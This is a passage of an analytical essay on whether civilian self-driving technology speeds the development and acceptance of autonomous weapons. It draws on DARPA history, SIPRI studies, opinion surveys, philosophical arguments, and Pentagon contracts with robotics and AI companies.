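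The air-defence contract came at the end of June and is worth nearly $20 million (Williams, 2026, *Marine Corps inks first contract for autonomous ground vehicle production*). Overland AI's vehicles will work alongside MADIS, a pair of crewed trucks that travel together and shoot down drones and low-flying aircraft (Vander Velde, 2025, *Rapid Innovation, Real-World Impact*). The Marines want to push further into contested areas with fewer people (Stars and Stripes, 2026).

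Seck (2026), in *USMC awards $20 million contract for first autonomous ground vehicles*, calls the Marine Corps award a first-of-its-kind production contract. Four weeks earlier, Forterra had called its own award the military's first large one for ground autonomy, and it had claimed another first in January 2025. Several awards can be called firsts because there have been so few contracts. Harper (2026), in *U.S. military gearing up for unmanned ground vehicle demo*, reported that in August 2026 the Pentagon was still preparing a joint demonstration of ground robots, planned for October in North Dakota. The awards in the table, which are only part of the Pentagon's spending on ground robots, total less than $190 million. Waymo borrowed $5 billion, more than 25 times as much, in a single round in September 2026.

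"Fully autonomous" in these announcements means that the vehicle drives itself, not that software chooses what to shoot at. Some air-defence weapons, such as the Phalanx, can already choose their own targets. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), found that armed forces intended such weapons to fire by themselves only when people could not react in time. If the Marines ever let an uncrewed air-defence vehicle fire by itself, the likely reason would be the speed of the incoming drones rather than the development of self-driving taxis.

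Military money also supported Overland AI's product. Overland AI says it went from a prototype for DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, to a production contract in less than three years. The Marine Corps' choice of Kodiak AI in February 2026 is better evidence of transfer from civilian work. Kodiak makes driving software for freight trucks and trained it on civilian highways. The Marines hired the company to put that software on ROGUE-Fires, a vehicle that carries missiles, according to Breaking Defense's *Kodiak AI lands Marine Corps deal to add driverless tech* (2026).

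Even so, the transfer took work. Under an earlier Army contract, Kodiak planned to spend one year adapting its software to military uses and a second fitting it to off-road vehicles, according to Bloomberg Government's *Army Moves on Self-Driving Battlefield Vehicles With Award*. Forterra was also already supplying software for ROGUE-Fires, so the Marines would have had self-driving missile launchers without Kodiak. Kodiak may make the launchers better or cheaper, or give the Marines a second supplier.

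Ukraine's army is short of people and uses ground robots to carry supplies and evacuate the wounded, which might make Ukraine the most likely place for faster progress. But operators have generally driven these robots remotely, using a video feed, and it is unclear how many can now drive themselves. *Forterra partners with Hypercraft on autonomous vehicle for high-risk missions* (Ceder, 2026) cites a Forterra spokesperson as saying that the company has completed 88 casualty evacuations in Ukraine, but that figure does not show how much of the driving the software did.

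### The military's part in creating the industry

Self-driving technology first moved from military to civilian use. In 2000 the US Congress set a goal of making a third of the armed forces' ground combat vehicles uncrewed by 2015. DARPA then offered a cash prize for a vehicle that could cross the desert by itself. No vehicle finished the first Grand Challenge in 2004, and the best one traveled less than eight miles. DARPA announced another race the next day. In 2005 five vehicles completed a 132-mile course in southern Nevada. Stanford University's entry, Stanley, won $2 million with a time of 6 hours and 53 minutes. A third contest in 2007, the Urban Challenge, added traffic.

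Sebastian Thrun, who led the Stanford team, later started the Google project that became Waymo. Chris Urmson, a leader of the Carnegie Mellon University team that won in 2007, co-founded Aurora. When it launched ROADS, DIU credited DARPA with helping to start the American driverless-car industry.

The armed forces wanted uncrewed vehicles before there was a civilian industry, and their prize money helped to create it. Driverless taxis and the driverless missile trucks that followed a few years later therefore both trace back to an older military programme, which makes it harder to read the sequence as a slippery slope from civilian to military use.

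Military demand did not produce the vehicles on time either. US law set a goal that a third of the armed forces' ground combat vehicles be unmanned by 2015, and the armed forces fell far short of it. They had the world's largest defence budget and prize-winning robots, but most of the people who had built those robots were working on cars.

### Why companies and armies work badly together

Boulanin (2016), in *Mapping the innovation ecosystem driving the advance of autonomy in weapon systems*, an earlier SIPRI paper, writes that civilian and military work usually diverge in development, when engineers turn research into a product for a particular user. Before that, in basic and applied research, there is often nothing to show whether a project is for civilian or military use. Military buyers care more about performance, reliability and survivability, while civilian buyers care more about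 price and ease of use. This would explain why object detectors were adopted for weapons so readily when driverless cars were not. An object detector such as YOLO is close to a research result, whereas a driverless taxi is the product of a very long development process aimed at city streets.

Money is also a barrier to military use. A defence company usually has one customer, its own government, and seldom develops a new weapon without some assurance of a sale. Boulanin cites a 2014 estimate that five of the largest American defence contractors together spent about $4 billion a year on research and development, less than half of what Microsoft or Toyota spent alone. Civilian companies had the money and the engineers, but they did not need military customers. Boulanin and Verbruggen found that information-technology companies and carmakers led the work on autonomy, but armed forces could rarely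 use the results without changing them, and the companies often had little interest in military contracts.

In 2019 Maaike Verbruggen, formerly of SIPRI, used these findings to challenge the common assumption that civilian innovation leads directly to autonomous weapons. Many companies, she argued, find that governments spend too little to make their purchasing rules worth the trouble. Engineers and officers seldom know one another, and the habits that make start-ups inventive do not suit defence ministries. Many engineers do not want to work for the military at all. Even when a company is willing, a ministry cannot turn its software into a weapon with a few small changes. The ministry still has to bring the technology up to military standards and develop for itself the functions that have no civilian use.

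Verbruggen thought these barriers were higher in some countries than in others. By her figure, 90% of technology workers in Israel, where military service is compulsory, are veterans, so engineers there already understand what soldiers need. In China the line between state and private business is blurred. If she is right, much of the difficulty depends on a country's institutions, which the country can change, perhaps quickly in a war.

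Soldiers' attitudes can also be a barrier. The 2017 study reported that military personnel often distrusted autonomous systems, and that some saw them as a threat to their profession. A driverless-car company with an excellent product that it was eager to sell to the military could still find that soldiers did not want it.

### What the road provides

Better contracts would not solve the technical problem. Boulanin and Verbruggen argue that autonomy is feasible only if developers can state the task as a mathematical problem and can map or model the surroundings in advance. City streets are unusually easy to map and model.

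A driverless taxi typically relies on a detailed map that people have made by driving the streets beforehand, as the teams at Fort Benning are doing now. The car works out where it is by comparing its sensor data with the map. Because the map already contains the lanes, crossings and traffic lights, the car can devote most of its computing power to things that move. Traffic rules help to predict those things, since a lorry will probably keep to its lane and stop at a red light. Other drivers also want to avoid a crash. If the car cannot work out what to do, it can stop and ask a person for help.

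On a battlefield, a map may be out of date after an hour of shelling. Open ground has no lanes, and the vehicle has to judge whether tall grass hides a ditch or how deep a puddle is. C4ISRNet (2022), reporting on an Army contest for off-road software, described rough terrain as a bigger problem than the one self-driving cars face. Jamming can block both satellite positioning and the link to a remote helper. Enemy vehicles do not keep to lanes, and enemy soldiers may use decoys or smoke to deceive the sensors. Stopping is usually the safe choice for a self-driving taxi, but it can be the most dangerous one for a military vehicle.

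Losing remote help would be a serious problem on its own. In California, Waymo's cars made 4.9 stops for remote assistance per 1,000 miles in the third quarter of 2026, or about one every 200 miles. If twenty supply trucks each drove 30 miles with their radios jammed, and needed help as often as Waymo's cars do, about three of them would stop during the combined 600 miles and be unable to get remote help. The number would surely be higher on a damaged track through unmapped country.

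Military transport behind the front is a more promising use, because the trucks can often keep to roads. The Army has paid for prototypes that would turn its existing supply trucks into uncrewed ones (U.S. Army, *Prototyping agreements awarded for Autonomous Tactical Vehicle System*). For reconnaissance in combat, the Army and DIU have had to start a separate project to adapt civilian driving technology (Mobility Engineering Technology, *US Army, DIU Partner on Prototype Software for Autonomous Ground Vehicles*). In the decision rule, the cost of adaptation (M) is so high for combat vehicles that civilian spending on the shared technology changes few decisions. Even Kodiak, which has done more than most companies to move from civilian to military work, still gives priority to highways (FleetOwner, *Autonomous notes*, 2026).

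### Verbruggen's conclusion after Ukraine

Verbruggen concluded that civilian innovation advances what is technically possible but does not automatically lead to major advances in autonomous weapons or their rapid spread. Three years later, Ukrainian soldiers were fitting explosives to racing drones. This seems to refute her conclusion only in part, because some of the barriers she identified failed more than others.

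The barriers between companies and ministries hardly mattered in Ukraine, because a soldier could buy a Mavic in a shop without the supplier's cooperation. Social ties grew quickly once volunteers were building drones for units at the front, much as one would expect from what she wrote about Israel. The need to adapt the technology remained a barrier for longer, because Ukraine had to collect its own battlefield images and design its own radios, which took years.

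*Assessing Autonomous Weapons as a Proliferation Risk* (O'Neill et al., 2024) treats the spread of autonomous weapons as inevitable. It separates a "minimum viable product", which is homemade or built from commercial parts, from systems bought ready-made from the arms industry and from "boutique" systems. Verbruggen's barriers apply well to the expensive end of that range, where a ministry signs a contract and waits for delivery, but badly to the cheap end.

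Her conclusion also holds up better for autonomous weapons than for drones in general. Almost all the drones that spread so quickly had a pilot, and many later gained only terminal guidance. Weapons that seem to choose their own targets, such as the V2U, appeared about six years after she wrote, and there were only a few types. The spread of drones was not automatic either, since American forces could have bought the same hobby drones before the war but mostly did not.

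Small drones moved into military use faster than self-driving cars partly because they were useful without any autonomy beyond stable flight. A piloted camera drone gave a platoon a view it had never had before, and armies could then add guidance a little at a time. A driverless car without its software adds nothing new, since armies already have cars and drivers. Armies could also buy drones, whereas Waymo sells rides and keeps its software, so an army cannot get it without the company's agreement. For drones, the place to intervene is the point of sale, which is why World Economic Forum (2022) carried a call for makers of quadcopters and small fixed-wing drones to check their customers and build in kill switches.

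Losing a self-driving military vehicle also costs far more than losing a small drone. An army can lose a $500 drone on every second flight and still gain more than it loses. Adding autonomy to the first 48 ROGUE-Fires vehicles cost about $620,000 each, as much as 1,200 such drones, not including the truck and its missiles. A commander therefore needs each vehicle to reach its destination reliably.

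Price and purchasing rules are probably not the whole explanation, though. Like Ukraine's aircraft, its ground robots are mostly cheap machines that local firms build for the army, under the same pressure and with the same freedom to improvise. If the robots depend on remote drivers more than the aircraft depend on pilots in the last stretch of an attack, the most likely reason is the difficulty of driving over terrain.

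Driverless cars may also have helped weapons less visibly, through computer vision and the chips that run it. Carmakers' interest must have drawn money and people into both, and some of the resulting work presumably ended up in the V2U. But phones, security cameras and warehouses also created demand for these technologies, so they might have advanced nearly as fast without cars.

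## Whether familiarity with civilian autonomy breeds acceptance of weapons

Armies have gained little equipment from driverless cars, but the cars could still make autonomous weapons more acceptable by getting people used to machines that make dangerous decisions. Anderson and Waxman predicted a version of this attitude-altering mechanism for generations that trust self-driving cars. Survey evidence for the prediction is weak. In the closest test so far, Americans who were more familiar with AI viewed driverless cars more favorably, but not autonomous weapons.

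### Four uses of autonomy, 2018 and 2020

*Adopting AI* (Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues, 2023) tests this by putting the same questions to two representative samples of 1,000 American adults, one in 2018 and one in 2020. The questions covered self-driving vehicles, autonomous surgery, automated cyber defence and autonomous weapons. Respondents rated their support from 1 (strongly oppose) to 4 (strongly support), with 2.5 as the midpoint. The weapons question described systems that target and fire without human input after activation, which is close to the Pentagon's definition.

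In 2020 the researchers also scored each person's familiarity with AI from 0 to 5. People got one point for using AI at home, one for using it at work, one for letting software such as Netflix's choose their films or music, and one for each correct answer to two questions about machine learning. The average score was 1.26. The 2018 survey measured familiarity much more crudely, so the results on familiarity come only from the 886 people in the 2020 regressions.

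| Use | Average support, 2018 | Average support, 2020 | Change in support per point of familiarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 2.35 | 2.41 | +0.093 |
| Surgery | 2.48 | 2.37 | +0.100 |
| Cyber defence | 2.57 | 2.36 | +0.061 |
| Weapons | 2.20 | 2.03 | −0.012 (not significant) |

The paper reports that going from low to high familiarity raised support by 9% for vehicles, 10% for surgery and 6% for cyber defence. Those percentages match the regression coefficients in the last column, which give the change in support per point of familiarity. By those coefficients, someone with a score of 5 would rate vehicles nearly half a point higher than an otherwise similar person with a score of 0, though very few respondents scored near 5.

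The estimate for weapons is close to zero. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.07 to +0.05 per point, so even the top of that range is only about half the effect for vehicles. Horowitz and his co-authors had expected weapons to be the exception. They reasoned that most people will never operate an autonomous weapon and know such machines mainly from news coverage and science fiction, so choosing films with Netflix would teach them nothing relevant.

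Support for autonomous weapons also fell between the two surveys, while support for autonomous vehicles barely changed. The surveys were only two years apart, with a pandemic in between, but if people were steadily getting used to autonomy, support for weapons would have risen.

Perceived need made more difference. On a separate question about how likely people were to support using autonomous weapons on a mission of high importance to national security, the 2020 average was 2.31, compared with 2.03 for autonomous weapons in general. Even the 2.31 was slightly lower than the 2018 average of 2.37.

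### Users and experts

The familiarity score combines using AI with knowing how it works, and the two seem to be related to support for autonomous weapons in opposite ways. When the researchers looked only at home and work use, support was 0.088 points higher for each place people used AI. The paper calls this statistically significant at the 5% level, but the standard error in its table is 0.050, so it falls just short. Each correct answer about machine learning was associated with 0.143 points less support, a statistically significant result.

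If both results are real, the combined score shows no effect because using AI and understanding it are linked to opposite attitudes. AI products are spreading much faster than knowledge of machine learning, so a society could gain many users who are mildly more tolerant of autonomous weapons and few experts to offset them. But the knowledge questions were hard (one asked which of four statistical methods is not "supervised learning"), the researchers suspect they were too hard, and some of the correct answers must have been guesses.

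Data on the use of ride-hailing apps such as Uber support the prediction more strongly. The researchers expected that people who already let a stranger drive them would be more willing to let a computer do it, and they found this. They made no such prediction for weapons, but each step up in how often people had used these apps before the pandemic was associated with 0.146 points more support for autonomous weapons. This association was highly significant and not much smaller than the 0.185 points for vehicles. People who are comfortable handing over control in one part of life may be comfortable doing so elsewhere. Frequent users may also be richer or keener on new things in general. The regressions adjust for age, sex, race, education, party and how urban the area is, but not for income.

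None of this establishes causation. The study also covers one country and predates ChatGPT, so its respondents had encountered AI mostly through film recommendations and voice assistants. Few of them had probably ridden in a driverless car. Researchers could run a better test when Waymo announces a new city, by asking residents about autonomous weapons before the cars arrive and again a year later, and comparing their answers with those of residents in a similar city without driverless taxis.

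### Nine countries in 2026

A much larger survey suggests the opposite. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 9,000 people in China, Taiwan, the United States and six European countries between January and March 2026. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). The uses ranged from analysing satellite images to a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention. The defence system was rated lowest in every country, but its average was below 4, the midpoint, only in Britain.

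The belief that AI is good for society was the best predictor of support, and it also predicted support for the automatic weapon. With the predictors on a common scale, the coefficients for that weapon were 0.74 for belief in AI's benefits and −0.17 for principled opposition to machines making life-and-death decisions. Jungherr and colleagues conclude that most people judge military AI as one more kind of AI, and suggest that everyday AI products such as smart toasters may shape opinion more than killer robots do.

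But the researchers' questions on benefits were about economic growth, government planning, communication between parties and voters, and threats to humanity's existence, not household appliances. People can expect AI to help the economy without having used it much, or use it daily at work and resent it. So the results of this survey and the one from 2020 can both be right if acceptance of autonomous weapons goes with enthusiasm for AI but not with mere familiarity.

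A test of Anderson and Waxman's prediction also has to control for enthusiasm, because an optimist about technology will probably like both driverless taxis and military AI, whether or not the taxis had any influence. Another result adds to the doubt. People who thought AI *dangerous* for society were also more supportive of the automatic weapon, the opposite of what the researchers expected. The researchers suggest that people who see AI as powerful may want their own side to have it. It is also possible that some people give high numbers to most questions.

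The attitude-altering mechanism works only if using civilian machines makes people more enthusiastic about letting machines decide. American surveys suggest that it often doesn't. The share of adults who had used a major AI tool rose from 50% in November 2024 to 72% in 2026, according to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*. Yet people were far less comfortable with AI making decisions about them than with using it themselves.

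Opposition to autonomous weapons did fall a little over part of the same period. Researchers at the University of Maryland found that in the summer of 2025, 74% of Americans favoured a treaty banning the development of lethal autonomous weapons, down from 81% in 2024. The drop is consistent with familiarity breeding acceptance, but wars, rivalry with China or declining faith in treaties could also have caused it.

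### What a rival's weapons do to support

Researchers have had more success changing opinion by bringing up other countries' weapons. *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* (Vigers and Lall) reports a Gallup poll of 3,128 Americans in spring 2025, in which 39% supported developing autonomous AI weapons and 48% opposed it. When respondents were asked to suppose that other nations had developed them first, 53% were in favour and 32% against. The share who strongly supported the weapons rose from 12% to 25%, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025).

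Competition from adversaries raised support by about as much before today's chatbots existed. Horowitz and his co-authors cite a 2018 Brookings survey in which 30% of Americans supported developing AI for warfare, rising to 45% if adversaries were doing the same. That increase of 15 percentage points compares with 14 in 2025. Baseline support was nine points higher in 2025, but the two polls used different questions, and wording matters a great deal on this subject.

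Two American polls from early 2026 asked different questions about AI weapons. ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), a survey of 2,200 adults for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, found that 29% were willing, at least in some circumstances, to let AI weapons kill in war without a person having the final say. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), a survey by a technology-policy think tank, found that only 21% favoured developing and deploying AI-controlled weapons, but another 49% wanted research without deployment. Gallup had asked only about development, which both the 21% and the 49% might accept. A nine-point rise between differently worded polls is therefore no evidence that people have grown used to the idea of AI weapons.

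An experiment can separate the effect of a rival from people's existing opinions because researchers randomly choose who receives the information. DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel (2025), in *AI on the Battlefield?*, told some of their 2,500 American respondents that other countries were already developing lethal autonomous weapons. Support rose whether those countries were rivals or allies. A decade earlier, Horowitz had similarly found that presenting the weapons as more necessary made people more willing to accept them, as he explained in *building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016), a post on the blog Duck of Minerva. Like the nine-country survey, the 2025 study found that people who favour AI in general also favour lethal AI weapons, but this finding was correlational.

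In the 2025 experiment, news of other countries' weapons did not make Americans less willing to cooperate internationally on limiting AI in war. Many people apparently want their country to have the weapons if others do, but would prefer that nobody had them.

Information about how the weapons perform also matters. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, by Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, reports an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Telling people about the risk of hitting the wrong target changed their support similarly in all four countries, but whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. Civilian machines could still affect support indirectly. If driverless cars convince people that software rarely makes mistakes, they may worry less about mistaken targets, and their support could rise without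 any change in their moral views. One would expect this from Volokh's account of attitude-altering slopes.

### The young

Anderson and Waxman were writing about generations, so differences by age may offer early signs. In the 2020 survey, a 30-year-old rated self-driving vehicles nearly 0.4 points higher than an otherwise similar 70-year-old, but age made no significant difference to ratings of weapons. In 2025, Gallup found that younger Americans were less likely than older ones to support AI-enabled weapons. They were also more pessimistic about AI's effect on national security, although people who used AI were more optimistic than non-users. So far, then, the generation most at ease with driverless cars has shown no sign of demanding that armies use similar technology.

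Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, describes an October 2023 experiment with nearly 100 senior officers. Each officer read nine descriptions of an imaginary AI-enhanced system in a war against a powerful enemy and rated how far they would trust it. The descriptions randomly varied features such as accuracy, human supervision and expected civilian deaths. Trust fell sharply when the system used lethal force autonomously. It also fell when the system lacked oversight, even if the officers learned that China or Russia was adopting such technology, although news of a rival does sway the public. These were senior officers, and future officers might respond differently.

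A month later Lushenko gave the experiment to nearly 500 cadets. They trusted the systems more than their future commanders did, and they were more willing to accept one that misidentified targets if it contributed most to the mission. This is some of the better evidence for a generational change. But he varied the weapons, not the respondents' experience of civilian AI, so rank and inexperience could explain the gap as well as a digital upbringing could. Both groups were also convenience samples, not representative of the armed forces.

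### If cars may decide, why not weapons?

Another link between cars and weapons depends on logic rather than habit. The logical slope is the claim that a society that lets cars make life-and-death choices in a crash cannot consistently object to weapons that make them. Dombrovszki (2021), in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, argues in detail that philosophers apply a double standard, since almost every objection they raise against autonomous weapons also applies to driverless cars.

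Dombrovszki's best example is responsibility. Suppose an autonomous weapon destroys a civilian village by mistake. Nobody can meaningfully punish the machine. Its programmers worked in teams on software that learns, so they could not foresee what it would do, and the commander who sent it may have understood it even less. Some philosophers conclude that such weapons are wrong because nobody would be answerable for the harm they cause. A driverless car that kills a pedestrian raises the same problem, with the manufacturer and the owner as the candidates for blame. Dombrovszki observes that scholars try to solve the problem for cars, and hardly anyone treats it as a reason to ban them.

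Dombrovszki is less convincing about mistakes. Human Rights Watch argued in 2012 that machines could not reliably tell soldiers from civilians. He replies that city driving looks no easier, since a car has to understand a police officer's hand signals and cope with drivers who break the rules. But drivers don't usually try to fool the car. He grants that deception is normal in war, but says everyone there has an interest in a clear line between fighters and civilians. Guerrillas who fight without uniforms, whom he mentions himself, have the opposite interest. He also expects autonomous weapons to operate only in militarised zones, where a fault would harm combatants, but the drones that hit Zaporizhzhia in 2026 were flying over a city.

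The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser had noticed the double standard in 2015, and looked for an objection that would apply only to weapons. Just war theory, the traditional ethics of when and how to fight, requires leaders to go to war for the right reasons, and they extended this requirement to every act of killing in the war. They imagined a sociopathic soldier who obeys the rules, spares civilians and fights for a just cause, but is indifferent to other people's suffering. They argued that anyone troubled by sending him into battle should be equally troubled by an autonomous weapon, because it cannot act for moral reasons either.

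A car cannot act for moral reasons any more than a weapon can, so they needed to explain why their argument did not also apply to driverless cars. They pointed out that people build cars to make travel safer, not to make lethal choices, and that cars would face such choices rarely, while weapons would make them continually. They added that they would not be greatly troubled if these replies failed, because perhaps no autonomous system is good enough to be trusted with decisions about life and death.

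Dombrovszki answers that soldiers are legitimate targets in war, so a fair comparison should count only the civilians each machine kills by accident, and by that count cars and weapons differ much less. This misses the point of the sociopath example, in which all the victims were legitimate targets. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser think that killing even a legitimate target is wrong if the killer acts without moral reasons, so leaving those deaths out of the count assumes that their view is mistaken.

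His other, better reply is that soldiers act on orders, so it may be enough for the commander to have the right intention, and the commander wants a weapon without feelings. The dispute is then whether one person's reasons can justify a killing that another agent carries out. We accept something like this for a missile, which has no reasons at all, but whoever launches a missile has chosen its target, while nobody has chosen the particular person an autonomous weapon kills.

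### Why the public might not follow the argument

Even if Dombrovszki is right that there is no moral difference between autonomous cars and autonomous weapons, accepting the cars would not necessarily lead people to accept the weapons. He concludes that we should welcome both technologies or rule out both, so someone persuaded by him could just as well turn against the cars. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser were willing to go some way toward rejecting the cars.

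His evidence also counts against a slippery slope from accepting driverless cars to accepting autonomous weapons. He complains that philosophers, who are trained to notice inconsistency, have looked forward to driverless cars while condemning autonomous weapons. If they can hold both views for years, voters who rarely think about either subject surely can too.

People's views are not very consistent, even about weapons. In the nine-country survey, Germans gave an average of 6.17 out of 7 to the statement that machines should never decide over life and death without human control. But they gave 4.15, slightly above the middle of the scale, to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. Perhaps the word "defence" reassured them, or they pictured tanks and not the people inside.

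Many people also seem to judge weapons by type. An American experiment in Herzog (2026), *Too Brutal for War*, varied a military strike's weapon type, expected civilian deaths and effectiveness. Civilian deaths had the largest influence, but respondents also relied heavily on fixed views about particular types of weapon. Someone who considers autonomous weapons forbidden, as many people consider poison gas, could reject them without comparing them with self-driving cars.

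Argument alone does not seem to overcome the objection either. Before asking about a treaty, the Maryland researchers gave people a briefing and the strongest arguments they could find on each side, all checked by experts from both camps. Three quarters of the respondents still wanted the ban. The comparison with cars may be more useful to a government that has already decided to build autonomous weapons, because officials can use it to answer critics who ride in driverless taxis.

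## Companies that take up military work and companies that refuse

Even if driverless taxis do not make the public want autonomous weapons, companies that grew up on civilian autonomy might want to sell them. Under this political-power mechanism, a company builds a civilian product, needs more revenue than civilian customers provide, wins a defence contract, and then uses its money and contacts to press for looser rules. Several companies have reached the defence contract stage, but it is much harder to find one that lobbied to loosen the rules on autonomous weapons. In the biggest dispute of 2026, the pressure came from the Pentagon, which wanted a company to drop its limits.

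### From civilian product to defence contract

Skydio fits the early part of the sequence best. In 2018 it began selling self-flying camera drones to consumers for about $2,500 each, in a market that DJI dominated with cheaper machines. In February 2022 the US Army, which by then could not buy Chinese drones, chose Skydio to supply short-range reconnaissance drones under a contract worth about $20 million a year and up to $100 million in total. In August 2023 Skydio stopped selling to consumers and kept its business, police and military customers.

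Auterion, the PX4 company, once excluded weapons in its ethics code, but in July 2025 it announced a Pentagon contract worth about $50 million to supply Ukraine with 33,000 kits that guide a drone onto a target its pilot has picked. Two months later it raised $130 million from investors. The kits cost about $1,500 each, many times the price of The Fourth Law's guidance module. Auterion's kits probably do more, but Ukraine could evidently get basic terminal guidance without them.

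Other companies added defence work to their civilian business. Kodiak won an Army contract worth $49.9 million in December 2022, when other driverless-truck companies were running out of money, and has kept its freight business. Applied Intuition began in 2017 by selling simulation software to carmakers. By June 2025 investors valued it at $15 billion, and in the same year it bought EpiSci, which develops autonomy for military aircraft. Defence was another market for much the same software. Applied Intuition's civilian business was growing at the time, so investor disappointment does not explain the move.

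The step that matters most for weapon autonomy is companies lobbying for looser rules on autonomous weapons, and there is little evidence of it. Skydio's chief executive has argued in Washington for restrictions on Chinese drones. Those restrictions bring Skydio customers but do not make it easier to field a weapon that picks its own targets. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not ban any type of weapon, so companies have little in it to lobby against.

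Companies could gain more by influencing what the armed forces decide they need. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set up Project Meridian, a commission on the future of warfare. Turse (2026), in *Pete Hegseth’s Military of the Future*, reports that it gives defence contractors and technology companies a leading part in military planning, and that its founding document lists AI and autonomy among the fields the United States must "dominate". If the commission recommends weapons that its members sell, it will be the clearest example yet of the political-power mechanism. But Hegseth announced it alongside a new Autonomous Warfare Command, so he already wanted autonomous systems before the companies advised him.

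### Google and Project Maven

Google is the best-known company to have refused military work, though it later reversed that position. In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven to have software identify objects in drone footage, and Google supplied some of the technology. When the contract became public in March 2018, several thousand employees signed a letter saying that Google should not be in the business of war, and about a dozen resigned. In June the company said it would not renew the contract, which ended in 2019. It also published AI principles that ruled out weapons and other technologies whose main purpose is to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people".

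When Google published its principles, it said it would keep working with the armed forces in other areas, and in December 2022 it won a share of a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $9 billion. In February 2025 it deleted the principles' section on weapons. Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI laboratory, and a colleague explained the change by saying that democracies should lead in developing AI and that companies and governments should work together on national security. OpenAI had made a similar change in January 2024, when it removed a general ban on "military and warfare" uses from its policies.

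Project Maven continued without Google. Palantir, a data-analysis company that had long worked for intelligence agencies, became its main supplier, and in May 2025 the Pentagon raised the ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract to about $1.3 billion. Maven is now a dashboard that shows commanders enemy forces. Michael Horowitz, a co-author of the 2018 and 2020 surveys on autonomy, once oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive on autonomous weapons. In *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, an interview with Jordan Schneider, he says the system may make increasingly specific recommendations to commanders. He worries more about senior officials trusting such tools too much than about drone swarms going out of control.

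Google's refusal lasted six years and eight months. It perhaps slowed Maven at the start, since Google had some of the best image-recognition engineers in the world, but there is no good public measure of any delay. Maven was never an autonomous weapon, because people decided what to do with its output. Google's withdrawal is therefore evidence of how easily the Pentagon can replace a supplier, but it shows little about how fast autonomous weapons arrive.

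### The robot makers' pledge

In October 2022 six robot makers promised not to weaponize their general-purpose robots or the software that runs them, and not to help others do so. They were Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and the Chinese company Unitree. They said they would review customers' plans where possible, and that they did not object to the weapons governments already used.

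As far as is known, none of the six signatories has publicly renounced the pledge, but the pledge has not kept guns off walking robots. Ghost Robotics, an American competitor that did not sign, had let a weapons company display a rifle on one of its four-legged robots in 2021. In 2024 the US Army tested a Ghost Robotics robot with a gun turret in Saudi Arabia. That May, Chinese soldiers showed a robot dog firing a rifle during an exercise with Cambodia. Observers thought it was a Unitree model, and Unitree said it did not sell to the Chinese military. If the observers were right, Unitree had the same problem as DJI.

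Boston Dynamics also shows that a military origin does not always lead to a weapon. DARPA paid for its early walking robots, which were meant to carry soldiers' loads, and the Marines gave up on the largest partly because it was too noisy. The company then found civilian customers in factories and on building sites, where a reputation for armed robots would hurt its business. Civilian sales can therefore discourage a company from making weapons, even though they can also give it the means to do so.

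### What the AI companies signed in 2025

On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. According to the office's statement (CDAO 2025), each contract is worth up to $200 million, and the Pentagon wanted the companies' technology and talent to develop AI agents for its work. Google had deleted its rule on weapons five months earlier.

The terms stayed largely hidden until The Intercept sued under the Freedom of Information Act. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, describes more than 400 pages of heavily redacted paperwork. The companies agreed to build prototypes that would improve "military advantage", help with military decisions, or otherwise be useful to the armed forces, in areas from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting". Under all four contracts, the company and the Pentagon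 share information with each other. Companies also had to predict the dangers their next models might bring, according to the AI Now Institute's partial reprint of the article. Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at Cambridge, told Biddle that engineers were working "in lockstep" with the Pentagon on surveillance, targeting and killing.

That reading goes somewhat beyond the quoted terms, which are broad enough to cover targeting but do not mention a weapon that selects its own targets. The contracts do show a much closer relationship than a software sale. A company whose staff spend two years solving military problems will probably end up with people who understand the customer and want to keep the work, and who form a constituency for it within the company.

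Another document from the same lawsuit, a version of an updated OpenAI contract, described models for national-security use with "minimal refusal rates", meaning that they should rarely decline a request. OpenAI says that this was an early Pentagon draft, that it rejected the wording, and that the final contract does not contain it. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that a government lawyer first confirmed the document as the signed version and then withdrew the confirmation. The Pentagon also denies that the phrase is in any active contract. Outsiders cannot check, because the corresponding part of the agreement that OpenAI signed on 27 February 2026 is blacked out. The Pentagon seems at least to have asked for such models.

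### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was a willing military supplier before the dispute. The main source on its early relationship with the Pentagon is the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin issued on 27 August. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The terms for military users always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but by January 2026 they allowed foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing these limits.

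In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered an "any lawful use" provision added to every Pentagon contract for AI services.

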